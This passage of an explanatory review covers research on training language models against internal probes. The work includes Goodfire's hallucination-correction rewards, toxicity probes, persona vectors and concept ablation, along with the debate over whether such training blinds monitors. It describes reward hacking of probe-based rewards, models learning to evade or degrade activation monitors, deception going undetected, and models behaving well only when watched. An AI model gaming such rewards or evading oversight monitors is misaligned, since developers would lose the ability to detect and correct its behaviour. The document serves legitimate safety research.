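To tell the three cases apart, the developer has to check replies that the probe passed, because every flagged reply contains an invented fact in each case. Among 100 passed replies, a fact-checker should find about 1, 12 or 34 with invented facts, depending on the case. The check has to be independent of the probe, which is possible for facts that somebody can look up but much harder for a model's reasons for acting.

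### Features as rewards

The most detailed test so far used probes to train a model to correct its own false claims. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, worked with Gemma 3 12B at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. Their method has five steps:

1. Gemma answered about 21,000 questions that call for long, detailed answers on subjects such as law, medicine and history.
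2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out about 5 million checkable claims from the answers and looked them up on the web. It found support for 65 per cent and judged 23 per cent to be unsupported. The rest were unclear.
3. The researchers trained one probe to find claims in the text and another to predict which ones Gemini would call unsupported.
4. They told Gemma which claims were suspect and asked it to maintain, correct or retract each one. Gemini graded the results, and the researchers trained two more probes to predict its grades for corrections and retractions.
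5. They then trained Gemma by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a high reward. When the detection probes flagged a claim, Gemma made 32 attempts to deal with it, and the reward probes scored its corrections and retractions.

These probes are small networks that combine activations from many tokens, so they are more flexible than a single direction.

The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new text, not those of the model in training. The model could therefore raise its score only by writing different text. The frozen copy also checked that each attempt was readable and specific, and a further penalty discouraged the model from drifting too far from its earlier version.

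Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, and the model learned to retract first. After 60 training steps, it retracted about half of the errors that the probes caught and corrected less than 3 per cent. The researchers had anticipated this and lowered the reward for retractions whenever retractions exceeded a target share of 40 per cent. When training ended after 360 steps, the model corrected about 17 per cent of caught errors and retracted 36 per cent.

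### What makes up the 58 per cent reduction

Prasad and colleagues report that the full system reduced invented claims by 58 per cent. They tested it on 999 new questions, with Gemini again checking the claims. The averages over three training runs show where the reduction comes from:

| | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 |
| Trained model by itself | 15.8 |
| Trained model, with corrections inserted into the text as it writes | 9.6 |
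| The same, after allowing for what the corrections fix and break | 7.4 |

Training alone reduced the errors by 10 per cent. The largest fall, from 15.8 to 9.6, came from inserting the corrections into the answer. A model makes fewer new errors in the rest of the text just after its own correction appears. The corrections and retractions then resolved about 3.1 of the remaining errors but also wrongly changed 0.9 true claims.

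The original model achieved a reduction of about 31 per cent when the researchers gave it the same detection probes and inserted its corrections in the same way. So more than half of the 58 per cent reduction was possible without training on probe scores. The 58 per cent result also involved picking the best of 32 attempts at each correction, but a single attempt achieved about 57 per cent.

Several controls address other explanations. The trained model averaged 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it did not simply make fewer claims. Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's 50.9 per cent of the time. Scores on ten standard tests barely changed, apart from a fall from 69.2 to 67.2 on one test of general knowledge. When the researchers instead trained Gemma to imitate the examples used to build the reward probes, the full system reduced errors by 39 per cent, but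 the model by itself invented as much as before. They evaluated this version in only one run, compared with three for the main results.

Training on the probes also made the model less likely to maintain true claims that the detection probes wrongly flagged. The original model maintained such claims 37 per cent of the time, while the trained model almost never did. The published rules reward only corrections and retractions, so they gave the model little incentive to learn to defend a claim. In about 3 per cent of answers, a mistaken correction disrupted the rest of the text. In one answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, the model wrote that it had never heard of the case, then repeatedly described it and retracted what it had written.

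### Whether the probes still worked afterwards

The detection probes caught about the same share of errors after training as before. They caught 10.9 of 17.5 errors per answer in the original model (62 per cent) and 9.6 of 15.8 in the trained one (61 per cent). A developer who counted only caught errors would have estimated that errors fell by 12 per cent, close to the 10 per cent that Gemini measured. But unlike in the worked example, the training never rewarded the model for avoiding detection. It used the detection probes only to select the claims for the model to work on.

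The reward probes faced a harder test, because training did raise their scores. To see whether they still worked, Prasad and colleagues used them to choose the best of 32 attempts by the trained model. The chosen attempts resolved about 55 per cent of caught errors whether the probes read the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's, so changes in the activations had done little or no damage to the probes.

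It is less clear whether the scores still separate good corrections from bad ones. Using the probes to choose among 32 attempts raised the share of caught errors resolved from 17 to 31 per cent in the original model, but only from 52 to 55 per cent in the trained model. Perhaps the trained model's attempts are all similar, so choosing among them makes little difference. The probes may also be worse at telling apart attempts that training has already pushed towards high scores.

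Gemini's web searches provide a measure that doesn't depend on activations, but it isn't fully independent of the probes because Gemini also supplied their labels. Training could therefore have favoured claims that Gemini wrongly accepts. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand to guard against this. In *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's announcement of the work, the researchers call the probes' survival "only a first data point".

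### Training on toxicity probes

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested whether probes still work after training, including both the probes used in training and others held back from it. They had a version of Gemma 3 1B without safety training write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. Either a text classifier or linear probes then picked the least and most toxic of the five, and the researchers trained the model to prefer the least toxic. Before this training, 23 per cent of the model's replies to new comments were toxic.

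| What picked the replies | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of held-back probes | AUROC of new probes fitted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The probes used in training also stayed accurate, with an AUROC of at least 0.977. Surprisingly, the probes in the first row became less accurate even though no probe was used in training. Keeping a probe out of training therefore doesn't guarantee that it will still work afterwards, and developers need to retest their monitors after any substantial training.

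Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model to prefer replies with low probe scores reinforces the features that the probes detect. It may also matter that the probes scored the original model's replies before training began, so the model could not affect the scores by changing its activations during training. Goodfire's frozen copy prevented this too.

In another experiment, researchers trained the model on toxic comments with a penalty on a probe's reading of its activations, so that training adjusted the weights directly to lower that reading. The share of toxic replies rose from 22 to 38 per cent without the penalty and to 35 per cent with it. The probes used in the penalty had an AUROC of 0.942 to 0.958, compared with 0.974 without the penalty, while new probes scored 0.957 to 0.973. The penalty therefore did little to reduce toxicity, without much harming the researchers' ability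 to detect it.

All of these results come from one run of a very small model, with 100 test comments, so a difference of three percentage points is three replies. The same text classifier labelled the data for the probes, picked the replies in the first row and scored the final results for toxicity, which may make training on the classifier look better than it was.

### Good predictors that make poor rewards

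A reading can also stay intact and still be a poor target for optimisation. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) describes a test with Octo-Base, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. Some of its sparse-autoencoder features correlated with task success. The researchers used these features as an internal reward, generating several possible movements at each step and choosing the one with the highest score.

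Choosing movements by the internal reward raised that reward well above that of randomly chosen movements, but the robot completed the task in only one of four trials, the same as when movements were chosen at random. The model completed all four when it acted normally, and three of four when the researchers sampled its movements without choosing by reward. With only four trials per method, a split as uneven as four successes to one would occur about one time in seven even if the two methods were equally good. The experiment changed no weights, so the failure came from choosing movements by a poor proxy and not from the model adapting to the reward.

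In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tested one direction in reading, steering and training. They gave Qwen 2.5 0.5B arithmetic puzzles that required combining a few numbers to reach a target. A linear probe on the activation at the end of the model's reasoning predicted, with an AUROC of 0.98, whether the answer would be right.

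Using the probe to choose the best of 16 answers to each puzzle raised accuracy from 55 to 67 per cent. But steering along the probe's direction had no clear effect, changing accuracy by between −7 and +2 percentage points compared with random directions. When the researchers used the probe's score as the reward in reinforcement learning, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points. They attribute the drop to features of style and structure that had correlated with right answers in the original data.

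After that training, the researchers steered along the same direction again, and this time it raised accuracy by 8 points compared with a random direction. A second direction that also predicted correctness, but was not used in the reward, still had no effect. If the change is real, training on the direction altered its interventional slope, much as θ depends on λ in Lucas's equations. But the first steering test used only 97 partial answers. In a test of that size, the standard error of such a difference is about 7 points, so chance could explain the change.

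Multiplying the probe's score by the result of an exact arithmetic check prevented the collapse, because wrong answers could no longer earn a high reward. Accuracy was slightly, but not significantly, higher than with training on the exact check alone. This solution requires an independent way to recognise right answers, and a developer who has one may not need the probe.

### Predicting and preventing changes of character

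Researchers can also use directions during training without rewarding or penalising a reading. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues studied directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and inventing facts. They computed each direction as the difference between the model's mean activations on replies where it was told to show the trait and replies where it was told to avoid it.

They then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on many datasets, some of which contained only narrow faults such as wrong answers to maths problems. After each run, they measured how far the average activation had moved along each vector, and a separate model rated how strongly the replies showed the corresponding trait. The two measures correlated at 0.76 to 0.97. The vectors could also help predict, before training, which datasets would cause a change. The relationship between direction and trait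 therefore largely held after the weights changed. However, the training did not reward a low reading along the vectors, so these correlations do not show what would happen if it did.

To prevent unwanted changes, Chen and colleagues steered the model *towards* the bad trait during training. Suppose a dataset contains flattering replies, and the model would fit them best if its projection onto the sycophancy vector were 3 higher. Ordinary training changes the weights until the projection rises by 3. If the developer adds 3 along the vector during training, the projection is already high enough, so fitting the replies requires less change to the weights. When the developer stops adding the vector after training, the model is roughly as sycophantic as it was at the start.

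This preventive steering limited the growth of the unwanted traits and preserved general ability better than steering against them after training. It works only if the vector has the same kind of effect as the weight changes it is meant to replace. If the vector only detected sycophancy, adding it would not help the model fit the flattering replies, and the weights would change as before.

*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt et al., 2025) introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes unwanted concepts during training. A person or a model first inspects candidate directions and selects those that represent unwanted concepts. The method then sets the activations' projections onto these directions to zero throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without them. After training, the model runs without this ablation.

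The method reduced the emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code to about a tenth of its usual rate, and the models still learned the coding task. As with preventive steering, training does not penalize a reading of the model's activations, and the researchers judged success by the model's answers, not its activations. Both methods depend on finding the right concepts before training starts.

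### The argument for a ban

Many people who work on AI safety think developers should never train on internal signals. Steven Byrnes (2026) quotes two well-known statements of the argument in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts favours partly better thoughts and partly thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique". He thinks developers should train only on a model's final output and reserve their tools for examining how the model reached it for discovering misbehaviour.

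The argument holds even if training on a probe sometimes works, because the developer still loses a reason to trust the probe. In the worked example, the developer cannot tell from the probe whether the behaviour fell to 10 per cent or stayed at 40. If the probe was the only way to detect the behaviour, a failure may go unnoticed.

### When the loop does not close

Byrnes accepts this argument for language models trained with today's methods. He thinks straightforward training on their internals is almost certainly a very bad idea, unless interpretability tools become good enough to detect every bad thought. But he argues that a different design could avoid the most obvious problem, and gives the human brain as an example.

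People feel bad when they believe that a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system takes some input from a person's beliefs. In his account, beliefs and desires occupy different parts of the brain. Beliefs change to predict the world better, while rewards change what a person wants, so the reward doesn't alter the beliefs it depends on. Learning that a friend is in pain may make someone want to help, but the bad feeling doesn't directly train the brain to believe that the friend is fine.

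On 13 February 2026, Byrnes added a correction saying that even in this design, rewards could reinforce undetected deception if it occurred by chance. He still considers the design more promising because rewards could not directly reshape the system's beliefs. He also thinks human compassion often fails in practice, so he doesn't treat the brain as proof that the method is safe.

Language models have no known division of this kind, since the same weights contribute to both what a model represents and what it does. A commenter suggested applying rewards only to the weights responsible for desires, but acknowledged that such weights may not exist. Goodfire's reward probes read a frozen copy of the model, which training cannot change. However, people use the trained model, and its activations can still change.

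### The case for research

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda (2026) objects to treating internal signals as a special case. All training pushes a model towards some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow measures of outputs but forbid measures of internals. Some aims may also be easier to specify in terms of internals, such as getting a model to behave well for the right reasons and not only because it detects that it is being watched.

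He argues that training might work because it tends to take the easiest route to a good score. An intervention has to be very robust if defeating it is the only way for the model to do well on a task. If the model can also do well by behaving as intended, the intervention only has to be harder to defeat than the intended behaviour is to learn. Nanda, a co-author of the concept ablation paper, says this seemed to work to some extent in that paper. The argument could also explain Goodfire's result, since a model that is unsure of a claim can easily say so.

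Nanda is more worried about developers who keep refitting a probe during training, like the repeated retraining in performative prediction. He expects that researchers could probably fit a new probe after training against a fixed one. If they refit the probe every 100 steps, training pushes against any probe they could fit and may produce a model that no probe can read. A commenter replied that if refitting worked once, there is no clear reason to expect it to work less well the next time. Nanda answered that the pressure accumulates over many rounds. Nobody in the exchange had data on this.

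Other commenters argued that a developer needs a detector that has not been used in training. If training on outputs goes wrong, the developer can examine the model's written reasoning and then its activations. After training on the activations, there may be nothing left to check. One predicted that companies would adopt a useful technique unless someone had shown that it damages monitoring, when they should have to show that it does not. Nanda replied that a model's internals contain more than one signal, so if linear probes fail, more flexible probes or other tools might still work.

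They also disagreed about how soon this will matter. Nanda thought adding internal signals to the training of leading models would be too much trouble unless it brought large gains. A commenter estimated that the necessary changes would take a few days.

### Goodfire's position and later arguments

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), an essay by Thomas McGrath, concedes that simple ways of training against a probe make the probe less effective without changing the behaviour. McGrath advises against fighting gradient descent, because blocking one direction will eventually fail if the data require the model to learn something. He proposes changing what the model learns from an example instead. For example, a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate slang should be able to learn the maths without the slang. He says that suitable methods exist but doesn't describe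 them in detail.

McGrath also proposes using some interpretability tools for training and different ones for testing. Training tools run constantly, so they have to be fast and use little compute. Testing tools, such as models that answer questions about another model's activations, can be slow and compute-intensive. He acknowledges that the separation may be imperfect if all the tools rely on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts. The toxicity results give some support to this concern, since held-back probes lost accuracy even when training used only text.

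*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a post from March 2026, argues that training on a model's internals is still the most promising way to align AI systems, because current methods only specify which outputs are good. It also warns that doing this carelessly could destroy researchers' ability to interpret the model without making lasting progress on alignment. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution interview from the same month, Goodfire's founders called their techniques immature and said developers probably shouldn't use them on the most advanced models yet.

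Invented facts and toxic replies were good first tests because people can recognise both without reading activations. Internal signals would be more valuable for detecting deception, which is harder to recognise from outputs, but it is also harder to check whether training against deception has worked. A developer who trained a model against one lie detector would need another reliable way to recognise lies, and Nanda wrote in February that he didn't trust any existing lie detector.
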